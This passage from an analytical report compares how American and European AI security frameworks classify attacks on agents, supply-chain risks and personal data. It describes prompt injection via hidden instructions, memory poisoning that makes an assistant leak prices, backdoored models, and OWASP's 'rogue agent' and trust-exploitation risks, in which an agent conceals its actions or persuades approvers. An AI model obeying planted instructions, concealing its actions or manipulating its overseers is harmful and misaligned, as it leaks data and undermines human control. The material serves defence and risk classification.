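The largest academic collection among these comparisons is Jilch's thesis at an Austrian university, *A comprehensive study about the current challenges in securing AI systems* (2021). It gathers 157 threats and risks from sources that include ENISA, NIST, Microsoft and MITRE's Adversarial Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS. It follows a different principle, sorting them into ten places, from raw data and datasets to the model, its inputs and its outputs. The sticker would go under input, the downloaded backdoor would probably go under the model, and the query about a person's record involves both input and output. The final group, for system-wide and broad concerns, takes up about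 21 of the collection's 48 pages. This rough measure supports the observation that many threats don't fit a single location, even in a scheme with ten. The thesis predates ENISA's 2021 report on machine learning and is too old to help with incidents like the hidden instruction.

*Framework Mappings*, a smaller example, sorts research papers by framework category. It lists 40 resources under OWASP's prompt injection entry and 13 under sensitive information disclosure. The 40 include papers on jailbreaks and a 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection that BSI and ANSSI also cite. BSI lists direct attacks (R26) and indirect ones (R28) separately, so OWASP's single prompt injection entry corresponds to two BSI entries.

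American reviews can easily overlook European taxonomies. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, a survey of frameworks by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, has detailed chapters on NIST, MITRE, CISA, OASIS, MIT, OCSF, OWASP and Amazon, but none on ENISA, BSI or ANSSI. A team that relied on the survey would learn how the American schemes relate to one another but would still have to work out the European equivalents. By contrast, a French working group has merged European and American taxonomies into one.

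### What a team loses by using one scheme

A company might report the hidden instruction only in NIST's terms, as indirect prompt injection with a privacy consequence. That report would identify the method precisely but have no label for the decision to let the assistant send files outside the company, so the team that manages permissions might not notice that it has something to fix. OWASP's excessive agency entry would draw attention to that decision. But an OWASP label alone doesn't specify the attacker, and the company needs to judge who could repeat the attack.

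If the company used ENISA's classes, it would report the same incident as "data disclosure", which could also describe a stolen database. BSI's R28 is more specific, but a summary that used only the class name, "evasion", could send an American colleague to guidance on image classifiers. If the company logged incidents only in ATLAS, it would have a good account of the attack but no entry for the wrong answer about the contract or for the innocent email that had the same effect. Its records would then make the assistant look safer than it was.

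Using all six schemes for every incident would take too long, and some labels would add nothing. A more practical approach is to record the facts first and to choose the labels afterwards. For the hidden instruction, the useful facts are:

- where the document came from and who could have edited it
- what the assistant was allowed to read and send
- which files left the company, and whether they contained personal data
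- whether a person approved the action
- what the team knows about the sender's intent, including "nothing yet"

An analyst can derive every row of the table from facts like these, but cannot recover the facts from a label. Besides the facts, two labels are usually enough, one for the method and one for the consequence. For a company that deals mostly with American partners, NIST's identifiers are a good choice for the method and OWASP's entries for the consequence. A German public authority may prefer BSI's numbers for both. Red Hat's *Harden your AI systems* likewise advises enterprises to use a set of frameworks, such as ATLAS, NIST and OWASP.

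The label also needs to include the edition, because BSI has renumbered its risks and OWASP's codes have changed meaning. In OWASP's 2025 list, LLM03 was supply chain. If OWASP has kept numbering its entries by rank, LLM03 in the 2026 list is excessive agency, so a company's records could list both the downloaded model and the overpowered assistant under the same code.

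## How do the schemes deal with AI agents?

A chatbot that obeys a malicious instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent can also send emails, delete files or make payments, because its developers have connected it to tools and given it permission to use them. The model and the attack may be identical in both cases, so the extra harm comes from the software around the model. Schemes that sort attacks by what happens to the model cover little of this harm.

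Aikido, a security vendor, notes that agents reuse stored information across sessions, roles and customers, and that they pick up plugins and work with other agents while running. An instruction that an attacker plants in memory may therefore take effect days later, in an unrelated conversation. By then, the agent may also be using components that the security team did not approve.

The Taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST has no separate branch for agents. An analyst would file most attacks on agents as indirect prompt injection, adding "compromise of connected resources" if the attacker reached other systems. This describes the entry point, which is usually the same as in other generative systems, but it gives the same label to an assistant allowed only to read a calendar and one allowed to move money. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative to define open standards for the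 identity, reliability and security of agents, according to Microsoft.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP's list for LLM applications already included excessive agency, but the project's leaders decided that agents needed more detail. They released a taxonomy of threats to agents in February 2025 and a separate Top 10 on 9 December. The table follows the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), and takes some definitions from the vendors Aikido and Auth0.

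| Code | Risk | What goes wrong | Case cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, for example with a hidden prompt | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
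| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a command that gives an attacker control of a server | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False data in the agent's memory distorts later decisions | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or intercepts messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads and grows across connected agents | None |
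| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive agent leads a person to approve a harmful action | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended scope and may conceal what it does | Replit |

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting models to tools.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that "these are not theoretical risks", but they cite a case for only six of the ten risks. They also don't separate researchers' demonstrations from attacks on real victims, which ATLAS's maturity grades would do. The evidence in the announcement is thinnest for the risks that involve several agents, ASI07 and ASI08.

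It is also unclear whether ASI10 requires an attacker. Auth0 defines rogue agents as compromised ones, whereas Sotiropoulos and colleagues refer to misalignment and self-directed action. On the second reading, ASI10 covers failures that the NIST and ANSSI schemes leave out.

The list describes the case of the office assistant that leaked files after reading a hidden instruction more usefully. The hidden instruction falls under ASI01, sending the files falls under ASI02, and ASI03 applies if the assistant's credentials gave it more access than it should have had. Different people in a company usually handle these three problems.

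### What ATLAS added

MITRE added its first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents in autumn 2025, working with Zenity. They fall into five groups by purpose:

- *Learning about the agent:* discovering its configuration, its data sources, its tools, and the triggers that activate it, such as an incoming email.
- *Stealing credentials:* taking them from the agent's configuration, or from internal documents that the agent can search.
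- *Changing its behaviour lastingly:* poisoning its context in general, its memory or a single chat thread, or editing its configuration files.
- *Collecting data:* using an organisation's AI services in general, the document databases behind them, or the agent's tools.
- *Getting the data out:* hiding it in an apparently legitimate action, such as an update to a customer record.

An attacker could combine several of these against an AI sales assistant. He learns that incoming email activates the assistant and that it can edit customer records. He then sends an email that plants an instruction in its memory. Weeks later, the assistant copies confidential prices into a record he can see. ATLAS can represent each step, including the delay between the email and the leak, which makes it easier to decide where to look for evidence.

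Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, and Apostol Vassilev of NIST sat on the expert review board for OWASP's agentic list. The American schemes therefore agree on agents partly because the same people worked on them.

The additions continued in 2026. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the project behind these additions had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, ten mitigations and 20 case studies by April. Not all of these concern agents.

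MITRE also investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) explains how the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS, drew the sequence of each attack and looked for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers rely on. A defence at a chokepoint can interrupt several kinds of attack, so the findings partly provide the priorities that the ATLAS matrix lacks. But they come from one product, and an agent with fewer permissions or a different way of adding tools may have other chokepoints.

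### ANSSI's two rules about actions

ANSSI's April 2024 guide has two recommendations that apply directly to agents. R9 is to configure an AI system so that it cannot automatically carry out critical actions, such as making bank transactions, publishing content, creating privileged users or reconfiguring a network. R27 is to limit or even prohibit automated actions that an AI system takes in response to uncontrolled input, such as emails or data from the internet.

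Whether R9 applies depends on how serious the agent's action is, and whether R27 applies depends on where its input came from. If an agent reads only internal documents but can rewrite firewall rules, R9 applies and R27 does not. If an agent reads suppliers' emails and reorders printer paper, R27 applies even though the purchase is hardly critical.

The reasons for the rules also differ. ANSSI bases R9 on the unpredictability of language models, including hallucinations, so the rule applies even when there is no attack. R27 follows a discussion of indirect prompt injection.

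R9 is stricter in French than in English. The English version lists "physical impact on humans" among the critical actions, while ANSSI's *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2024) lists "impact direct sur des personnes" (direct impact on people). An agent that rejects benefit claims would fall under the French wording but arguably not the English. ANSSI treats the French text as the reference.

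Both rules depend on people to judge correctly which actions are critical and whether to approve them. Approval can fail when an agent's confident explanation persuades the operator to accept a harmful action, a risk OWASP lists as ASI09. It can also fail because an employee who approves 200 requests a day may stop reading them.

### The zero trust principles

*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, a joint paper by BSI and ANSSI from August 2025, is subtitled "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems". Privacy Daily names CNIL as BSI's partner, but ANSSI lists the paper among its own publications. According to the catalogue entry at Uniandes, a Colombian university, the paper has six principles and does not prescribe particular technologies. The table adds an illustration of how each principle might apply to an office assistant.

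| Principle | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | The assistant proves its identity and has only the rights that the current task needs |
| Input and output restrictions | A filter checks documents before the model reads them and messages before they leave |
| Sandboxing | The assistant runs code in an isolated environment |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | Staff can see what the assistant did and stop it |
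| Threat intelligence | The security team follows new attacks and adjusts the defences |
| Awareness | Employees know that a document can contain instructions for the assistant |

The paper covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, BSI's three usual classes. The agencies therefore kept their old scheme for attacks but changed their advice about the system around the model. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short summary of the paper, also recommends transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions, similar to R9.

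These principles are useful because filters can fail. BSI's November 2025 guide on evasion attacks says that "currently there is no single bullet proof solution". The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry, and that hidden instructions in an email compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research. Since a model may obey such instructions, the limits on its permissions determine how much damage follows.

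### Does ANSSI's guide leave out agents?

The *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026), published by the French cybersecurity hub Campus Cyber, gives measures for carrying out each of ANSSI's 35 recommendations. Its preamble contains the sentence "ce guide ne traite pas des sujets d'agentique" (this guide does not deal with agentic topics), but "this guide" could mean either ANSSI's or Campus Cyber's own.

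ANSSI's stated scope covers summarising documents, extracting information, chatbots and generating source code. The French text uses the word "agents" only in "agents conversationnels", meaning chatbots. The recommendations go further than the stated scope, as a comparison with OWASP's ten risks shows.

| OWASP risk | Closest ANSSI recommendations | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | R25 (filters), R27 | Little, for a single agent |
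| ASI02 Tool misuse | R9, R26 (secure links to other applications) | Non-critical actions after trusted input |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | R26, R35 (regular reviews of access rights) | Rights that one agent passes to another |
| ASI04 Supply chain | R3 (assess libraries and modules) | Components that an agent adds while running |
| ASI05 Code execution | R30 (no automatic execution of generated code in development) | Code that an agent runs in production |
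| ASI06 Memory poisoning | R4 (assess external data sources) | The agent's own memory |
| ASI07 Inter-agent communication | R26 (authenticated and encrypted connections) | False messages from a genuine but hijacked agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | R15 (a way to work without AI), R28 (isolation) | Faults that spread between agents |
| ASI09 Trust exploitation | None | All of it |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | R9, R29 (logging) | Recognising that an agent has left its scope |

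The guide covers reasonably well the case of a single agent that uses plugins, though it doesn't call it an agent. It largely omits memory and groups of agents. Campus Cyber's sentence therefore fairly describes ANSSI's declared scope, but a company that skipped the guide because of it would miss R9 and R27.

Campus Cyber also departs from the sentence in places. It mentions an "agentic system" when explaining how a wrong answer could trigger an automatic action, and under R35 it advises companies to treat generative AI systems as privileged users. When two AI systems communicate, it recommends passing on the user's access token, a digital proof of what that user may do, and using it to decide what the systems may do.

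This keeps an agent from exceeding the rights of the person who asked, but a hijacked agent can still do anything that person could do. Campus Cyber's advice also assumes that a user's request started the dialogue, whereas an incoming email can start one with no user present. For the simple case of one user and one AI system, Campus Cyber says a company can instead restrict the system's own account, or combine that restriction with the user's rights.

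### European guidance in 2026

In June 2026, ANSSI's list of AI publications included new papers on software inventories for AI and on the G7's cybersecurity work, but no guide specifically about agents. ANSSI's synthesis of threats around generative AI (CERT-FR, 2026) still refers readers to the 2024 guide. Cyberagentur, a German government agency separate from BSI, has called for treating agents as security-critical from the start because they can trigger operational actions.

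ENISA's July 2026 paper on frontier AI is mainly about attackers who use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities faster. Some of its advice is relevant to agents, such as using AI workflows with human checkpoints and architectures that assume an intruder is already inside, but it does not classify attacks on agents.

ENISA's paper is hard to reconcile with R9 on one point. ENISA warns that human committees may be too slow to approve changes in the few minutes before an automated attack succeeds. Providers of critical services may therefore have to let systems install security patches autonomously, although a faulty patch could cause an outage. ANSSI's examples of critical actions don't mention patching, but a change to a hospital's servers would be hard to call non-critical. A company could follow both agencies by using conventional automation for patches and keeping the language model out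 of the decision, but this would not be easy if it wanted an agent to write and install the patch.

### Naming attacks or restricting actions

The American schemes have mostly responded to agents by naming new attacks, and ANSSI by setting limits on what a system may do. Names help testers and investigators. A tester who sees the term "memory poisoning" knows to check whether an instruction survives into the next session, but R9 would not prompt that check. ANSSI's limits help against attacks that nobody has named yet. ANSSI wrote R27 more than a year before MITRE added its agent techniques, and a company that followed R27 would already have limited the damage from several of them.

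Restrictions also make agents less useful. Many companies buy agents to read incoming messages and act on them without supervision, which R27 discourages. An agent that needs approval at every step may save little time. Campus Cyber softens the rule by tying human validation to the impact and risk of the action. This seems sensible, but it lets low-impact actions go ahead without approval, and the sales assistant in the ATLAS example leaked prices through a routine update to a customer record.

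The contrast seems to come at least as much from the purpose of each document as from its origin. An authority that advises government offices has to tell them what to allow, whereas MITRE wants to record what attackers do. Aikido reports that OWASP's agentic list includes a principle of "least agency", under which an agent should get only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* describes similar advice from several national agencies, which recommend ideally using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. BSI names attacks in detail.

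### How fast the documents change

| Document | Releases | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly by May 2026, irregular before | One month |
| OWASP's agent documents | Taxonomy in February 2025, Top 10 in December 2025 | 10 months |
| BSI's *Generative AI Models* | May 2023, April 2024, January 2025 | About 11 months, then about 9 |
| NIST's taxonomy | January 2024, March 2025 | 14 months |
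| ANSSI's guide | April 2024 | No revision by August 2026 |
| ENISA's threat landscape for AI | December 2020 | No new edition known |

ATLAS is clearly the fastest to update, and ENISA's taxonomy and ANSSI's guide are the slowest. In between, Europe's BSI is ahead of NIST, with three editions in about 20 months compared with two in 14. Release dates don't measure how much changed, though. BSI extended its report from language models to image and video generators, while a monthly ATLAS release may add only a few entries.

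ENISA can also write quickly. Its July 2026 paper went from an internal draft on 4 May to final edits on 18 and 19 June, with comments from national incident response teams and crisis authorities in between. The need to consult member states therefore does not fully explain why ENISA revises its taxonomy slowly. MITRE has gone further by creating a rapid response report for new incidents, which Cunningham and Dotter say is meant to produce defensive guidance sooner.

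Texts that change slowly have advantages. A public authority can write R9 into a contract in 2024 and audit the supplier against the same wording two years later. Staff learn the rule numbers, and groups such as Campus Cyber can spend their time on implementation because the text is stable. Rules about actions also stay relevant longer than lists of attack techniques, because a bank transfer is as critical as it was in 2024, however an attacker gets the agent to make it.

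Readers may mistake an old text for a complete one. ANSSI states that its recommendations fit the threats on the day of publication, and CERT-FR calls for regular reassessment because the uses of generative AI change quickly. An auditor working from a guide with no recommendation on agent memory has no reason to ask about it. A company can reduce this risk by putting the stable rules in its contracts and policies and choosing its tests from a dated release of ATLAS.

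## How do they treat the supply chain?

Organisations rarely build every part of an AI system themselves. The model may come from one company, the training data from another, the software libraries from volunteers and the computing power from a cloud provider. The American schemes treat these sources mainly as entry points for attackers. ANSSI does too, but it also asks whether the organisation can trust the supplier and, for hosting, which country's law the supplier must obey.

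### What counts as the supply chain

NIST's supply chain heading contains only model poisoning, but MITRE's ATLAS technique *AI Supply Chain Compromise* is broader. It covers attackers who get into a system through its hardware, its data and annotations, its AI software or the model itself. MITRE adds that the attacker sometimes needs further access to complete the attack, for instance to deliver a backdoor's trigger. The sub-technique *Hardware* covers tampering with the supply of specialised processors such as GPUs.

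OWASP's supply chain entry fell from third to fourth in 2026 because excessive agency moved above it, so the drop is little evidence of a change in the risk itself. The entry now covers misplaced trust, which brings it closer to ANSSI's concerns.

The broadest definition comes from guidance that agencies on several continents share. ASD (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, counts training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of the supply chain. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* includes the US National Security Agency (NSA) in its list of agencies and links to both NIST's taxonomy and the ATLAS technique. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* gives the same six components. An American agency therefore endorses a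 much wider definition than the one in NIST's index.

| Scheme | Where the supply chain appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | A heading beside the attacker's four goals | Model poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique for getting into a system | Hardware, data, AI software, models |
| OWASP | A ranked risk | Outside components and misplaced trust in them |
| ENISA (2021) | Part of "compromise of application components" | Weak surrounding software, such as a flawed library |
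| BSI | Several risks, including R1 and R19 | Dependence on an operator, altered models |
| ANSSI | Recommendations on suppliers and hosting | Libraries, data, model files, cloud providers |

### Libraries, data and model files

In its 2024 guide, ANSSI recommends listing every library and external module in a project and assessing how far the organisation can trust each one (R3). R4 applies the same rule to outside data, including training sets from the internet, datasets used to test performance, and documents that the model consults in production. Someone who controls the test data can make a poor model appear to perform well.

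ANSSI suggests assessing data against criteria from CNIL and "Datasheets for Datasets", an academic proposal for documenting how and why a dataset was made. For libraries, it refers readers to its own guide on digital risk and to documentation from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. R3 has no scale of trust, so two teams could rate the same library differently.

R6 concerns the files in which developers store a model's parameters. Some formats can also contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so a person who only wanted to try out a model could give an attacker control of the computer. ANSSI recommends formats that strictly separate parameters from code, such as safetensors, and wants organisations to forbid others, such as Python's pickle format.

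R6 is much easier to check than R3 or R4, because a simple scan can find pickle files. But it protects the computer that loads the model and doesn't change how the model behaves. If an attacker has trained a backdoor into the parameters, as in the earlier case of the downloaded model, it works just as well from a safetensors file.

### Who is responsible for what

An organisation can outsource hosting, training and testing separately, and ANSSI wants the risk analysis to record who does each. A hospital that rents a finished chatbot has no access to the model file, so it can't apply R6 itself. It has to put the requirement in the contract and either trust the supplier or ask for an audit.

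On 11 February 2025, ANSSI ran a crisis exercise at Campus Cyber based on two compromises of an AI supply chain. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that the exercise involved more than 200 professionals and 70 companies. Participants observed that AI adds new suppliers, such as data sellers and model providers, to a chain that organisations already struggled to control. They recommended choosing models and suppliers rigorously and auditing suppliers regularly. They thought suppliers have a duty to protect their customers, but customers also have to check what they use.

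The participants thought this applied particularly to open-source models, because a customer can inspect the code. The argument is only partly convincing, since reading the code may reveal a vulnerable library but would not reveal a backdoor in billions of parameters. ANSSI notes that the recommendations summarise the discussions and do not commit the participants or organisers, so they are best read as informed opinion.

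### Trusted hosting and SecNumCloud

ANSSI's recommendation R11 is to host an AI system in environments that match its security needs during training, deployment and production. The agency considers a model as sensitive as the data that went into it. A ministry that trains a model on confidential files therefore has to protect the model's parameters as carefully as the files, even after deleting its copy of the training data.

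R14 applies to organisations that choose a public cloud, a hosting service that many customers share over the internet. ANSSI recommends a SecNumCloud service if the data is sensitive, if the system's effect on the business is critical, or if the organisation doesn't trust the system's users.

SecNumCloud is ANSSI's set of requirements for cloud providers. A provider applies to ANSSI, agrees an evaluation strategy and undergoes an evaluation by an approved centre before ANSSI decides. According to ANSSI's *SecNumCloud pour les fournisseurs de services cloud*, the resulting qualification lasts at most three years. Many of the requirements are ordinary security practice, such as incident procedures, backups and penetration tests. The current version, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), also has a section on protection from non-European law. Together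 with the rules on where data may be kept, its main requirements are:

- The provider has its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state.
- Companies based outside the EU may each hold at most 24% of the provider's capital or voting rights, and at most 39% together. They may not have a veto or appoint most of the board.
- The provider stores and processes customers' data in the EU and administers the service from there.
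- A subcontractor from outside the EU, or under non-EU control, must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. This includes logs, user identities and other technical data.
- The provider must be able to keep the service running with its own skills or with services available from at least two outside companies, unless the subcontractor is itself SecNumCloud-qualified.

The rules allow some flexibility. For example, staff outside the EU may provide customer support if the provider documents what they can do and controls their access from within the EU. A qualified provider may also sell unqualified services, so ANSSI tells customers to insist that the contract describes the service as qualified.

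SecNumCloud does not ban American technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French group Thales, partners with Google Cloud, and ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) names S3NS's cloud as a qualified service. Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* claims that the service "offers immunity from non-European extraterritorial laws", meaning laws that a state applies beyond its borders.

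Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, was more cautious than the sellers who use the word "immunity" when he spoke to a parliamentary inquiry on 30 April 2026. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026), he describes the qualification as the highest guarantee available today against the effects of such laws. He also says that nobody has a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology, and that Europe's position would quickly become untenable without updates. A provider like S3NS could therefore probably keep its service running for a while after a cut-off, but not indefinitely.

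Qualification also covers only the hosting service, not the model a customer runs on it. A poisoned model would be just as dangerous on a SecNumCloud server, so R14 does not replace R3, R4 or R6.

### The February 2025 risk analysis

The risk analysis that ANSSI published for the Paris summit divides the AI supply chain into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. ANSSI and its co-signers warn that the suppliers of each may differ considerably in how well they handle security. Four of the risk scenarios involve suppliers or dependence on them:

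- An attacker compromises the infrastructure that hosts or manages the AI system. The agencies call this a "plausible and critical attack vector".
- An attacker exploits a weakness at a supplier. Developers often build open-source libraries into larger frameworks, so an attack on one library could affect the whole system.
- An attacker corrupts a database that developers use for training, and the model later gives wrong answers. The agencies think this takes significant effort, because developers' practices already make models more resilient, but it could be particularly dangerous in health or physical security.
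- An organisation relies on AI so heavily and for so long that people can no longer take over if it fails.

The last scenario has no attacker and no particular supplier. It would apply equally to a factory that built its own model and dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

For prevention, the agencies recommend mapping the supply chain and checking whether data and software vendors meet security standards, have a good reputation and are financially healthy. Finances matter because a supplier's bankruptcy could interrupt a service just as an attack could. The agencies also recommend checking whether the contract lets the customer take its data back, and whether the customer could move that much data in the time available.

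The questions don't mention the supplier's nationality. Agencies from 18 countries besides France, including Canada, India, Singapore and South Korea, co-signed the analysis, but no American agency did. The analysis builds on guidelines that CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued in 2023, so the lack of an American signature doesn't show that the Americans disagreed. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), the French version, lists CNIL and the research institute INRIA among the French institutions that contributed to the work.

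### A bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program. If attackers compromise a library, an organisation can use its SBOMs to find which of its systems contain it. A bill of materials for AI would extend the idea to models and datasets.

Strubel told the inquiry that buyers know less about the software they buy than about a sausage, which they can trace back to the pig. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he named two open-source components that attackers had recently booby-trapped by infiltrating the communities that develop them. One was Axios, and the other, transcribed as "LightLLM", was probably LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models. Even when defenders discover such an attack quickly, they struggle to trace every program that reuses the code. He added that neither the French state nor companies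 have a complete map of their software.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose a first form of traceability through the software bill of materials (SBOM). Strubel wants to extend the requirement to AI, and ANSSI is pursuing this in the G7, whose members include Germany, Italy and the United States. The bill of materials therefore does little to distinguish European from American thinking. R3 already refers readers to CISA for advice on the software supply chain, and the only guide to bills of materials that the February 2025 analysis lists in its references comes from India.

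ANSSI's existing texts already require much of the information that such a list would need:

| Document | What the organisation should record |
|---|---|
| ANSSI, R2 | Third-party libraries, data sources and interconnected applications |
| ANSSI, R3 and R4 | External libraries, modules and data sources, with a level of trust for each |
| ANSSI and partners, February 2025 | AI components, other hardware and software, and datasets, including their nature, source and processing |

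The February 2025 entry is the most complete, because it covers hardware and data processing before training. But these instructions for mapping a system don't set a common format. If every supplier described its datasets in its own way, a customer with 50 AI products could not search the lists for one compromised source.

A bank could learn from even a perfect list that its chatbot uses a certain model, but not that the model has a backdoor. The list would be most useful after someone had found the backdoor, when the bank needed to know within hours whether it was affected.

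### Is dependence on foreign suppliers a European category?

The American taxonomies have no category for a supplier that is subject to another country's law. NIST and ATLAS classify what attackers do, and complying with a lawful order is not an attack in their sense. OWASP's "misplaced trust" could cover such a supplier, but only if read broadly. ENISA's 2020 groups fit better, since a foreign order to stop a service could count as a legal threat or an outage.

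American policy outside the taxonomies shows a similar concern about foreign suppliers. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the French inquiry, said that the United States had started to recommend against buying Chinese routers and that China was taking a similar approach. This is a politician's summary in the Assemblée nationale's record, but it indicates that governments on three continents share the concern. ANSSI addresses it in R14 of its AI guidance, while the American taxonomies leave it to other parts of government.

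"European" is also too broad a label. BSI's list includes dependency on the developer or operator (R1) regardless of nationality, so a company in Munich faces this risk whether its model comes from California or Paris. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale about Amazon's cloud services, the French government stated that the German certification scheme uses a different and independent evaluation system, and that remarks by BSI's president did not commit France or the EU.

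The question is still open at EU level. In a written question, *Recul en matière de souveraineté numérique*, the French deputy Sabatou complained that the European Commission was dropping immunity from foreign law from its planned cloud certification scheme, even at the highest level. Strubel was more optimistic in April 2026. He thought the revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act had opened the debate on non-technical risks, because the Commission had included a specific mechanism for them. For now, the strict version is best described as French rather than European.

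### Security threat or industrial policy?

The argument for treating foreign dependence as a security threat is that it can compromise the confidentiality of data and the availability of services. Under the US Cloud Act or China's intelligence law, a state could obtain a customer's data from a supplier, and the customer would have no way to appeal. Through export controls, a state could make a supplier switch off a service, which Strubel calls a "kill switch". He told the inquiry that encryption doesn't protect against the Cloud Act and that these powers are already being used against France, although his opening statement gave no example.

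Strubel also argues that the test should be what another state could do, whatever its intentions. The United States is an ally, but some technology choices last 20 or 30 years, and nobody can guarantee that alliances will stay the same for that long. He insists that industrial policy does not influence ANSSI's security judgements. He compares this to aviation, where some officials check the safety of both Airbus and Boeing and others promote Airbus.

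Some of ANSSI's decisions support him. It qualified a cloud that relies on Google's technology. R34 forbids sending sensitive data to public AI tools on the internet, and it lists DeepL, a German translation service, alongside ChatGPT and Gemini. ANSSI would probably have left DeepL out if it had designed the rule to help European companies.

There is also a substantial case for calling it industrial policy. The caps on foreign ownership exclude some companies no matter how good their security is, and the beneficiaries are mostly European. The French government's answer on trusted cloud services, also published by the Assemblée nationale, combines the security requirement for sensitive data with support for a European cloud industry under France 2030, a public investment plan. Strubel acknowledges that ANSSI helps direct some of that money and that the products it qualifies are mostly French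 or European. He also expects European alternatives to cost more and rarely perform as well.

BSA, a software industry lobby, objected that SecNumCloud's description of extraterritorial laws is so broad that it could cover laws behind legitimate government action, including French action. BSA has a commercial interest, but its objection is fair because a French court can order a French provider to hand over data, and foreign customers might see that as ANSSI sees the Cloud Act.

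The two explanations apply to different parts of SecNumCloud. The rule that a foreign subcontractor must have no technical access to data is a security measure on any definition, because it removes a route to the data. The ownership caps also have a security purpose, since a provider operates the service and its owners may be able to use it to reach the data. But no security analysis produces exactly 24% and 39%, and a different cap would change which companies can compete. The caps address a real risk, but they also favour European industry.

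CERT-FR's *Cloud computing* (2025), a threat report from ANSSI's incident response team, also keeps foreign law separate from attacks. It discusses extraterritorial laws in the introduction and covers profit-driven attacks and espionage in separate sections. A company could do the same in its risk register by recording "foreign legal order" as a threat to confidentiality and availability without calling it an attack.

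How much this matters depends on the organisation. LSTI, a company that carries out SecNumCloud evaluations, reports in *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* that a decree of April 2026 requires the French state to use SecNumCloud services for certain sensitive data. Outside such cases, organisations are free to choose, according to the government's answer. A town library with a chatbot about opening hours has little reason to worry about the Cloud Act. A defence supplier that wants to analyse confidential designs could run a downloadable model on a qualified cloud. That would reduce the legal risk from the host, and the supplier would keep a copy if the model's developer withdrew it. The supplier would still have to find out who trained the model and on what data.

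## How do they treat personal data?

ANSSI leaves personal data out of its guide as outside its expertise and refers readers to ENISA, BSI, NIST and CNIL. The list includes a US agency, NIST, even though Europe has one of the world's strictest data protection laws, the GDPR. The United States has no comprehensive federal equivalent.

### Security agencies and data protection authorities

ANSSI's position reflects how European governments divide the work. Cybersecurity agencies advise on protecting systems, while data protection authorities such as CNIL enforce the GDPR, which gives people rights over information about them. If a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has this role for many of the largest technology companies, as its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*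 (2026) explains. National authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

Security agencies and data protection authorities ask different questions about the same model. If a hospital trains a model on patients' letters, a security agency wants to know who can reach the letters and the model. A data protection authority also wants to know whether the hospital had a legal basis for the training, told the patients, and needed all the letters. The hospital could therefore have broken the law even if the model withstands every known attack.

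According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), several technology companies planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. The users had connected their own accounts, but the people who wrote to them probably did not know. The regulator told the companies that such training does not comply with the GDPR, and they dropped the plans. The case involved no attacker, and the closest category in the six schemes is BSI's R2, under which an operator may train on what users enter.

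Data protection authorities also intervene earlier, when training data is collected. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest considering synthetic data first and excluding sites that clearly oppose collection. A security taxonomy usually takes the dataset as given and covers how someone might steal or corrupt it.

The division is not strict, because the GDPR requires organisations to secure personal data. CNIL therefore also gives security advice, such as using verified software libraries and secure file formats, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* (2025). This advice closely resembles ANSSI's recommendations R3 and R6. In R25, ANSSI also suggests filtering "private details" out of a model's answers.

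### Whose information does each category protect?

All six publishers have a category for attacks that extract information. That information may matter to the person it describes, such as a patient, or to the organisation that owns the model, which may want to keep its parameters, instructions or business data secret.

| Scheme | Category | Protects the person in the data | Protects the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
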